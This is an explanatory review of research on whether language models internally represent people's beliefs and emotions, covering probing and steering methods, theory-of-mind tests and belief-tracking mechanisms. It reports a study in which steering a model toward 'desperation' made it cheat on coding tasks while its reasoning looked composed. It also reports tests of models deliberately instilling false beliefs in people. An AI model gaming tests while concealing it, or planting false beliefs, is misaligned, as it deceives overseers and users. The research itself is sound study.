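# Whether language models internally represent human psychology and respond to how stakes are framed

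## What does it mean for a model to represent human psychology or respond to stakes?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People wrote most of the text the models are trained on, so researchers have asked how much human psychology the models learn from it in addition to grammar. Users have a more practical reason to be interested, since they want to know whether pleading with a model improves its answers.

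A shopkeeper might paste in a customer's review and ask a model whether it is positive or negative, then ask again and add "This is very important to my career". *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added this sentence to ordinary test prompts. The shopkeeper's two prompts set the same task but differ in framing, which is the wording around the task. The version without the added sentence is the baseline prompt.

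One could make two claims about this pair of prompts. The claim about representation is that the numbers inside the model contain information about people, such as the reviewer's annoyance or the shopkeeper's worry about her job. The claim about framing is that the added sentence changes what the model writes.

The representation claim and the framing claim can each be true without the other. If the model's internals clearly represent the shopkeeper's worry, but the model answers "negative" both times in the same words, the representation claim holds and the framing claim fails. The answer could also change without anything inside the model that represents a worried person. Every added word alters the computation a little, so on a borderline review even a sentence about the weather might change the answer. Or the word "important" may appear in the training text near longer and more careful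 writing, so the model continues in that manner. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence about what the model encodes, and the two claims call for different experiments.

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Developers first adjust the model's parameters over an enormous body of text so that it assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

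Learning to predict text might teach a model something about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of why. In a short story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. A predictor that didn't account for what Linda doesn't know, or for what David wants, would have little basis for predicting that ending over a glowing reference.

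Andreas illustrated the same argument with a toy experiment. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whom the text never identifies. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it generated that author's propositions 89% of the time. The network was never given author labels, but information about the author helps predict the text, which is what the network was trained to do. Real authors are far messier, and Andreas says that real models do not infer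 authors' states so cleanly.

A base model continues documents and makes only a rudimentary assistant. After pretraining, developers post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines one character, the Assistant persona, out of the many that the model learned to simulate during pretraining. They compare the Assistant to a character in a story and the model to the story's author. They are unsure how completely this explains how assistants behave.

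In the shopkeeper's prompt, a representation of worry inside the model might be of the shopkeeper's worry, the reviewer's, or that of the Assistant, whose reply comes next. A researcher who finds such a representation must still show whose worry it is.

### Probes and steering

A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) examines Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called activations. Each layer changes these lists and passes them to the next, and the final layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token.

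A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects labeled texts, such as letters from anxious writers and letters from calm ones, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. She fits the classifier on most of these activations and tests it on the rest. Choi and Weber did this for pairs of emotions in Reddit comments, fitting on 80% of the examples and testing on the other 20%.

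The simplest kind of probe is made by subtracting one average from another. The example below uses invented values and activations with only three numbers each, far fewer than in a real model.

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the anxious letters | (3, 4, 1) | 14 |
| Average of the calm letters | (1, 2, 1) | 6 |
| A new letter | (3, 3, 5) | 12 |
| A calm letter | (1, 2, 4) | 6 |
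| The same calm letter after steering | (3, 4, 4) | 14 |

Subtracting the calm average from the anxious average gives (2, 2, 0), the direction that separates the two groups. A text's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the number in the same position in the direction. The new letter scores 2×3 + 2×3 + 0×5 = 12. The two averages score 14 and 6, so a sensible cutoff is the midpoint, 10, and the probe labels the new letter anxious. The letter's third number is large but doesn't affect the score, because the two groups did not differ there. More elaborate linear probes learn their weights by training, but they still compute a weighted sum like this one.

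Steering uses the same direction to change the model's processing. While the model processes the calm letter, the researcher adds (2, 2, 0) to its activation. The later layers then receive (3, 4, 4), which scores the same as the average anxious letter. If the model uses this direction, its continuation should become more anxious, and subtracting the direction should make it calmer. In general, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

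*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common form of the recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition. This method averages the differences in activations at the last token across many pairs of contrasting prompts, then adds the result at every token during generation. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disturb a model's output, so a good experiment needs a comparison. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length. If those produced the same change, the chosen direction would have no special connection to anxiety.

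### Three grades of evidence

Researchers write "the model represents X" based on evidence of varying strength. The weakest is decoding, where a probe recovers X from the model's activations on new examples of the kind of text it was fitted to. Transfer is stronger, where the same probe also works on a different kind of text. For example, if every anxious letter used to fit a probe mentions a hospital, the probe may have learned to detect hospitals rather than anxiety, and would then do badly on anxious emails about tax. The strongest evidence is intervention, where changing the activation pattern linked to X changes the model's behaviour in the way that X would predict.

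A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas reviews, shows all three to some degree. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable. On IMDB film reviews, that unit's value predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. Liking or disliking a product is a shallow piece of psychology, and film reviews are fairly similar to product reviews, but the result goes well beyond decoding.

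Decoding alone is weak evidence partly because a probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave the same probes a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which tag went with each word.

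A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer, which can fit more complicated patterns, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the more flexible probe could memorise nearly any labelling of the words, we learn much less about ELMo from its 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the scores on real and random tags selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

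Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels comes solely from the probe, not the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. This matters for studying a writer's mood, which is a property of at least a whole sentence.

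Researchers can adapt the general idea if they can guess which shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will yield a success when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes with the real labels scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher probing for anxiety could similarly shuffle labels among letters on the same topic.

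Even if the probe passes every such check, Belinkov's main objection still applies. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, so its success does not show whether the model uses the information. To find that out, they have to change the model's activations and measure the effect. The studies he reviews suggest that models use some of the information a probe can decode, but not all of it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that a high probing score did not necessarily mean the model would perform much worse without the property. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural agreement to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at examples that test agreement.

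Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. In his example, a street map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink that the printer had in stock. A walker's route depends only on the streets, so for the walker the map represents the streets and not the ink. By this standard, a successful probe is evidence that a state carries information about a feature, but not that it meets the other conditions. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "representation" more loosely, for any internal pattern that carries information about something, whether or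 not the model uses it. This usage is convenient for describing experiments, as long as use is treated as a separate question.

Even when they succeed, probing and steering experiments show only what information a model represents and how it affects the output, not whether the model has experiences. An internal pattern could represent "worry" and lead the model to write worried prose whether or not the model felt anything, and the experiments would give the same results. Yetman notes that representations need not be conscious, and that the standard examples in cognitive science are subconscious. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions such as "desperate" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed its behaviour by steering with them, but they stress that their results do not imply subjective experience.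 Prompt trials can't settle the question either, since they record only what a model writes or does.

### What a change of framing might change

"The output changes" is also too vague to test, because the shopkeeper's plea could affect several things. It might affect accuracy, which is the share of reviews the model labels correctly. It might affect style or effort, so that the label stays the same but the explanation is longer, checks more details or has a warmer tone. Or it might affect willingness to act. For example, the model might refuse her request to post fake five-star reviews, then comply when she mentions her career. Researchers can measure accuracy with an answer key, but for the fake reviews they have to count how often the model complies.

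Results on one of these outcomes cannot be assumed to hold for the others. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually shift average accuracy only slightly, but they could still alter a model's tone or conduct. Li and colleagues scored some tasks automatically and had 106 people assess GPT-4's answers to open-ended ones. People may well prefer a longer, more earnest answer even if it is no more correct, so the two kinds of score should be interpreted separately.

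A model can also act differently without sounding different. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the Sofroniew study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. In those cases, a researcher could not have detected the effect from the tone of the replies alone.

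## How well do models predict what people think and do?

A model's activations could contain detailed information about the shopkeeper's worry even if the model predicts her next action poorly. Behavioural tests measure only the predictions. A researcher gives the model a story or a description of an experiment, asks what somebody in it believes or will do, and compares the answer with the correct one or with what people actually did.

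Most of these tests concern theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel and use that to predict their actions. The best known is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced for children in 1983. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reprints a version that researchers have used on language models. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label. The model has to say what she believes is in the bag.

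The right answer is chocolate. Characters in stories mostly believe what is true, so a model could often answer questions about their beliefs by repeating the facts, but doing that here would give the wrong answer about Sam.

Kosinski gave this story to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and measured the probability it assigned to the next word. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" 99% and "popcorn" 0%. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, it gave "popcorn" 100%. For the 2024 published version of his study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks by hand. The newer GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review.

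### Comparisons with adults

Adults are a harder comparison than six-year-olds. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, and ran each test in fifteen separate chats per model. About 50 people took each test, and 1,907 took part in the whole study. Both the models and the people made almost no errors on the false-belief test. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints (a friend in a stuffy room remarks that it's hot) and stories involving lies and misdirection, and lower only on faux pas.

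In one faux pas story, Lisa visits Jill and calls her curtains horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information to tell. When asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. It could make the inference but did not commit to it when asked directly. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original question, to which the correct answer is always "no". But on new stories, some of which implied that the speaker did know, it answered no differently than it did on neutral stories. Its high score probably came from a tendency to answer that people don't know things.

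In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models and people reason about beliefs about beliefs. "I think that you believe that she knows" contains three mental states, which makes it third-order, and the test statements went up to sixth-order. They wrote seven short stories with 20 true-or-false statements each, half about mental states and half about plain facts. They collected 29,259 human responses, one per person. On the mental-state statements, GPT-4 scored 89% and people scored 90%. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 84%, and GPT-3.5 scored 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

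Street and colleagues also claim in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeds adults on sixth-order statements, where it scored 93% and adults scored 82%. Their own significance test found no reliable difference at that order. It found one only at the fifth, where people did better. They used just 14 statements at each order, presented in four conditions. They based the human score on the majority answer to each statement, and a majority is usually right more often than the individuals in it. GPT-4 therefore roughly matched the accuracy of a crowd, which is harder than matching that of a typical adult.

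The models may have seen the answers before, since psychologists have published these tests for decades and the training data may well include them. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new items with the same logic but different content, and GPT-4 did about as well on them. Street and colleagues used unpublished stories and kept them out of their paper. These precautions make it unlikely that the models succeeded by memorising answers, but they are weaker evidence against a memorised plot. In many textbooks, one person puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the first person comes back and looks in the old place. A model that had learned this plot could pass new tests that follow it.

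### Changing the story

Ullman kept the plot but changed one fact, so that the character's belief should change too. In the table, "chocolate" is the right answer only in the first row.

| Change to Sam's story | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
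| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Small changes in formatting also affected the model's answers. For the transparent bag, Ullman also had the model complete "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". It favoured "popcorn", the correct answer, but favoured "chocolate" when there was an extra space before one sentence of the story.

Kosinski argued that either models have theory of mind or the tests psychologists use on children don't measure it. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that we have other reasons to think children reason about minds, so a test can be informative about them even if it isn't informative about a program, which may reach the answer in some other way. He also argues that a few failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably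 memorised the easy ones, but you couldn't tell that from its score of 99%.

This argument assumes that the altered stories are trivial for people. Strachan and colleagues tested this on 757 participants. The GPT models did poorly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the alterations. A wrong answer to one of these stories is therefore weaker evidence against a model than it appears.

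More recent models handle most of the alterations. By 2026 Ullman's stories had been public for three years, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested several reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning switched off. The percentages below are their average scores over ten questions in the middle column and four in the last.

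| Model | Labels, testimony and transparent bags | Object in plain view after someone moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

There are very few questions, but the failures in the last column are consistent. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Claude predicted the chest, and the summary of its reasoning called the story a "classic false belief task".

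That remark suggests the familiar plot misled it. De Haan and colleagues instead suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, had reached a similar view by altering the transparent-container story a little at a time. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what it holds. If newer models fail for the same reason, much of their weakness is in reasoning about sight and objects rather than about belief. The models' answer may also be defensible, since a person might well walk to the chest out of habit before noticing the flower. De Haan and colleagues tested only models, so we don't know how many people would give the same answer.

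GPT-5 does very well when the physical scene is easier. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models assigned probabilities to the places where a character might look for an object. GPT-5 put about 100% on the container that matched the character's belief and 0% on the true location. GPT-4o was erratic, and sometimes chose the container now standing where the right one had been, as if the character would remember the position rather than the container.

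It's less clear that reasoning itself caused the gains. De Haan and colleagues attribute them to more reliable use of an ability that models already had. But Gong and colleagues compared models on three other theory-of-mind benchmarks and found that accuracy tended to fall as chains of thought grew longer, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

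### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

Riemer and colleagues (2024), as described by van Duijn and colleagues, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting other people's mental states or behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. They argue that a model playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock may correctly predict rock and then play scissors, even though paper would win. They also argue that nearly all benchmarks test only literal theory of mind.

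Even within literal theory of mind, a model can infer a belief correctly and still mispredict the resulting behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

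Gu and colleagues used language models to generate 3,600 stories and kept the 1,147 in which three human annotators judged every part valid. They tested 21 models. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other strong models answered more than 95% of the awareness questions correctly. GPT-5, GPT-4o and several others were at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the behaviour question. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did best on that question, with 84.1%. Most models did even worse when asked whether the action was reasonable.

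Some of the weaker models predicted behaviour far less accurately than guessing would. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, but Claude 3 Haiku scored 23.6% on behaviour, despite scoring 87.2% on awareness. It must have regularly predicted that Mary would report mould it had said she didn't know about. One possible reason is that stories seldom mention mould unless somebody is going to find it, and a model trained to continue text may have learned this better than it learned what shoppers do. Contamination is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model that had seen the answers would score higher on behaviour.

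When models have to act on what they predict, their performance seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can plan and carry out actions that give somebody a particular belief. When that belief was false, GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than the human participants' rate, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 21 points lower. In Decrypto, a word-guessing game that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, models did worse than people, and reasoning models did worse than older ones.

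### Predicting the results of experiments

A model can also try to predict what real people did in an experiment. No writer chooses those results in advance, unlike the answers to the stories about Sam and Mary.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects, which are the differences that a message or wording makes to the average answer. The researchers gave GPT-4 the profile of an imaginary American and the text that participants had read, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for many profiles and compared the averages between conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear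 relationship. People who tried to forecast the same results did no better.

Published results could have been in GPT-4's training data, so Hewitt and colleagues separately analyzed experiments that had not been published before that data ended. The correlation for these was 0.90. Recalling published findings therefore can't explain the whole result, although GPT-4 could still have drawn on older studies of similar questions.

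Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4 tended to overestimate effects, so a model like it might help someone choose the better of two campaign messages but mislead them about whether either is worth the money. It was also much less accurate on a further set of megastudies, which compare many treatments at once.

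A model can also get the average opinion right while missing how much people disagree and who disagrees with whom. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer political survey questions in the role of different Americans. The averages were close to those in a real national survey, but ChatGPT's answers varied too little from person to person. The relationships between respondents' characteristics and their opinions also often differed from those in the real survey.

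Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur to predict individual choices. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning from reward. During training, the model predicted each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

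Centaur predicted the choices of participants held out of its training data better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than the mathematical models that psychologists had designed for the task. But these participants had done the same experiments as those in the training data, so Centaur could have done well just by learning how people usually behave in each one. Binz and colleagues therefore tested it on a familiar task with a new cover story, a task with an additional option, and logical reasoning problems of a kind absent from the training data, and it still did better than Llama.

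Centaur's activations also predicted brain scans of people making choices or reading sentences better than Llama's did, even though Centaur's extra training used no brain data. This is a form of decoding and has the same limits as any other probe. It indicates that the activations and the scans carry some of the same information, but a model and a brain can process that information in quite different ways.

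In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding challenged the idea that Centaur simulates cognition. They replaced the descriptions of some tasks with an instruction to give one fixed answer. A person would follow this instruction, but Centaur often still predicted the choices participants had made under the original ones, so it must have been relying on other cues in the transcripts. One likely cue is a participant's earlier choices, since someone who has picked the left-hand machine ten times will probably pick it again. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) removed this cue by having Centaur generate a participant's whole series of choices itself, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

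## Do models track other people's beliefs and traits internally?

A model that answers "chocolate" in the story about Sam's bag may represent her belief, or it may only have learned how stories like this usually go. Researchers have looked for the belief in the model's activations to tell the two apart.

### What Noor knows about the milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM, a collection of false-belief tests and similar tasks. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story.

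| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | True as far as Noor knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers ran stories like this through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and saved the activations of its attention heads at the last token. Each layer has many attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every head, the researchers fitted one probe to predict the third column of the table and another to predict the fourth.

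An all-knowing reader's beliefs were much easier to decode than the protagonist's. The best head predicted the all-knowing reader's beliefs with 97.8% accuracy, and many others came close. For the protagonist's beliefs, the best head reached 78.3%, and most heads did no better than guessing (50%).

Zhu and colleagues interpret the all-knowing view as the model's own belief. But a probe could predict that view from whether the statement names the milk that the coworker put in the pitcher, which involves nobody's beliefs. Predicting Noor's view also requires information about whether she saw the swap. Neither fact helps without the other, since the almond statement is true for Noor in one version and false in the other. A linear probe couldn't combine the two facts if a head carried them separately, so an accuracy of 78% suggests that the model had already combined them to some extent. Probes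 with a hidden layer scored higher, but they could have combined the facts themselves.

Zhu and colleagues then asked the model multiple-choice questions about what the characters believed. Without steering, Mistral was right 95% of the time when the character saw the change. When the character missed it, Mistral was right only 33% of the time and mostly answered with the facts instead of the character's belief. Steering towards "true for the protagonist" made almost no difference, but a second direction worked much better. It came from a probe that predicts both columns of the table at once, and it pushes the activations towards the last row, where the statement is true for Noor but false in the story.

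| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, away from the all-knowing view | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, towards the last row | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, towards the last row | 63% | 74% | 38% |

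After steering, Mistral got both versions of a story right almost twice as often, so it must have become better at distinguishing characters who saw the change from those who didn't. DeepSeek-7B-Chat improved on one version and got worse on the other, and it got both right about as often as before. Steering may have pushed it towards attributing mistaken beliefs to everyone. The direction affects both models' answers, but only the Mistral results are good evidence that it helps a model track who knows what.

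The direction also transferred to other tasks to some extent. On stories where the character missed the change, the direction fitted to belief statements raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what the character would do next from 30% to 40%. On false-belief questions from ToMi, a benchmark with a quite different story format, it raised accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions gave 63.3%. Mistral's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the direction captures more than BigToM's phrasing.

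Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, found a similar result in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as well as text. They made short clips in which two agents move between rooms and a closed door blocks an agent's view. Probes on many attention heads, from the middle layers onwards, could distinguish correct accounts of an agent's belief from incorrect ones. This information was more widespread than in Mistral, perhaps because the world in the clips is so simple. The study had only 148 samples for fitting and checking the probes, so it is fairly limited evidence that beliefs can be decoded.

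### How a model looks up who knows what

A probe can detect information about Noor's belief without showing how the model uses it to answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this process for very simple stories, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". The correct answer for Carla's belief about the cup's contents is therefore "coffee", and for Bob's it is "unknown".

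The model finds the answer using what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom. The attendant tags your coat with a number, gives you a ticket with the same number, and later uses the ticket to find the coat. In the paper's terms, the tag is the address, the ticket is the pointer and the coat is the payload. Attention matches the pointer to the address. Each attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a list called a key for each earlier token. To score an earlier token, the head multiplies the query and that token's key position by position and adds up the results, as a linear probe does with its weights. It then copies the most information from the tokens with the highest scores.

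For the question about Carla and the cup, the process has four steps:

1. The model marks each character and object by its order of appearance. Bob and the bottle get markers for "first character" and "first object", and Carla and the cup get markers for "second". Prakash and colleagues call these ordering IDs. They appear at the tokens for the characters and objects in layers 20–34.
2. The model copies the markers to the token for the matching drink. The "coffee" token now carries "second character" and "second object", which are its tag. It also carries "second drink", which is the information to retrieve. This happens by layers 33–38.
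3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their markers to the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. These markers are the ticket. They match the tag on "coffee", so attention retrieves "second drink".
4. "Second drink" now becomes the ticket for another lookup. Between layers 52 and 56, it leads attention back to the same token to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

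If the question is about Bob and the cup, the ticket combines "first character" with "second object". Neither drink has this tag, so the answer is "unknown".

The model retrieves a position first and the word later. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model reads a story without knowing what the question will be. It therefore makes sense to label information so that it's easy to find, rather than work out the answer to every possible question in advance.

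### Testing the lookbacks

The evidence comes from swapping activations between stories. The researchers ran the model on two prompts, saved the activation at some token and layer in one run, and pasted it over the corresponding activation in the other. They used 80 prompt pairs per experiment.

In one experiment, the correct answer for the original story above was "coffee". In a second story, Carla and her cup came first, the drinks were different, and the correct answer was "tea". The researchers pasted the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story. Pasting it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as one would expect if the model had already retrieved the word. But pasting it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories and didn't appear in the tea story. This result makes sense if the pasted activation means "first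 drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

Another experiment tested whether the model makes two copies of the markers. When the researchers swapped the activations for the characters and objects, the answer changed to the other drink only if they also kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies changed together and still matched, so the answer usually stayed the same.

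If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a marker for the sentence about who can see whom, then uses it in a third lookback to retrieve information about Carla when it processes the question. To test this, they took activations from a story where Bob could see Carla and pasted them into one where he couldn't. Replacing activations at the visibility sentence in layers 10–23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to replace both, which fits the idea that a ticket and a tag have to match. They suspect that the model retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but they couldn't determine this from stories with only two characters.

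These interventions are much stronger evidence of causal use than Zhu and colleagues' steering, because the researchers predicted particular wrong answers and the model produced them. But the stories cover a narrow range, following four templates with different names, containers and contents. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The researchers chose all three models for doing well on the stories and analyzed only examples that each model answered correctly, so the experiments don't explain the models' mistakes. With three characters, the models could still handle stories in which nobody could see anybody else, but none reliably handled stories in which some characters could.

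In the two-character stories, nobody has a false belief; Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. Much of the task could be described as remembering who handled which container, with no reference to minds. Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same lookbacks in BigToM, where characters such as Noor do have false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment on those stories. The model also held the same kinds of information in different parts of its activations in the two sets of stories. The procedure seems to generalize, but a direction for "second drink" found in the restaurant stories might not work in Noor's café.

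Work on tracking objects suggests that the process is not specific to beliefs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-70B tracks the contents of boxes as a text describes changes to them. Probes detected no consistent record of all the boxes at the last token. The model assembled information about the box in question only after the text had named that box. If beliefs work the same way, a model reading about Bob and Carla stores labelled pieces of the story, from which it can work out either person's belief when a question requires it, rather than keeping a running summary of what each of them thinks.

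### Larger models and different wording

Zhu and colleagues studied two small models that often failed the test, so the probes may underestimate what better models encode. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes, including Meta's Llama-2 family, with and without fine-tuning. Others' beliefs were easier to decode from larger models, and fine-tuning on instructions or human feedback mattered even more.

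Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so a probe has more parameters and can more easily memorise its training examples. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto et al., 2025) uses control tasks to check for problems like this, and concludes that the belief representations are structured and not just a by-product of spurious correlations. Like Zhu and colleagues, it finds that editing activations can correct wrong answers about beliefs, but its method doesn't require training a probe.

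Models' answers about the restaurant stories show a similar pattern. This table gives the accuracy Prakash and colleagues measured for some base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Nobody sees anybody: base / tuned | Story says who sees whom: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% / 95% | 6% / 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% / 96% | 43% / 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% / 35% | 12% / 9% |
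| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% / 72% | 29% / 31% |

Tuning helped the Qwen models a great deal, but it made little difference in the Llama models once characters could see each other. The gains may not all come from better tracking of beliefs. The prompt begins with six rules about how to answer, and a base model may do badly simply because it doesn't follow them. Probing helps here because it can find information about a belief even if the model never answers in the right format.

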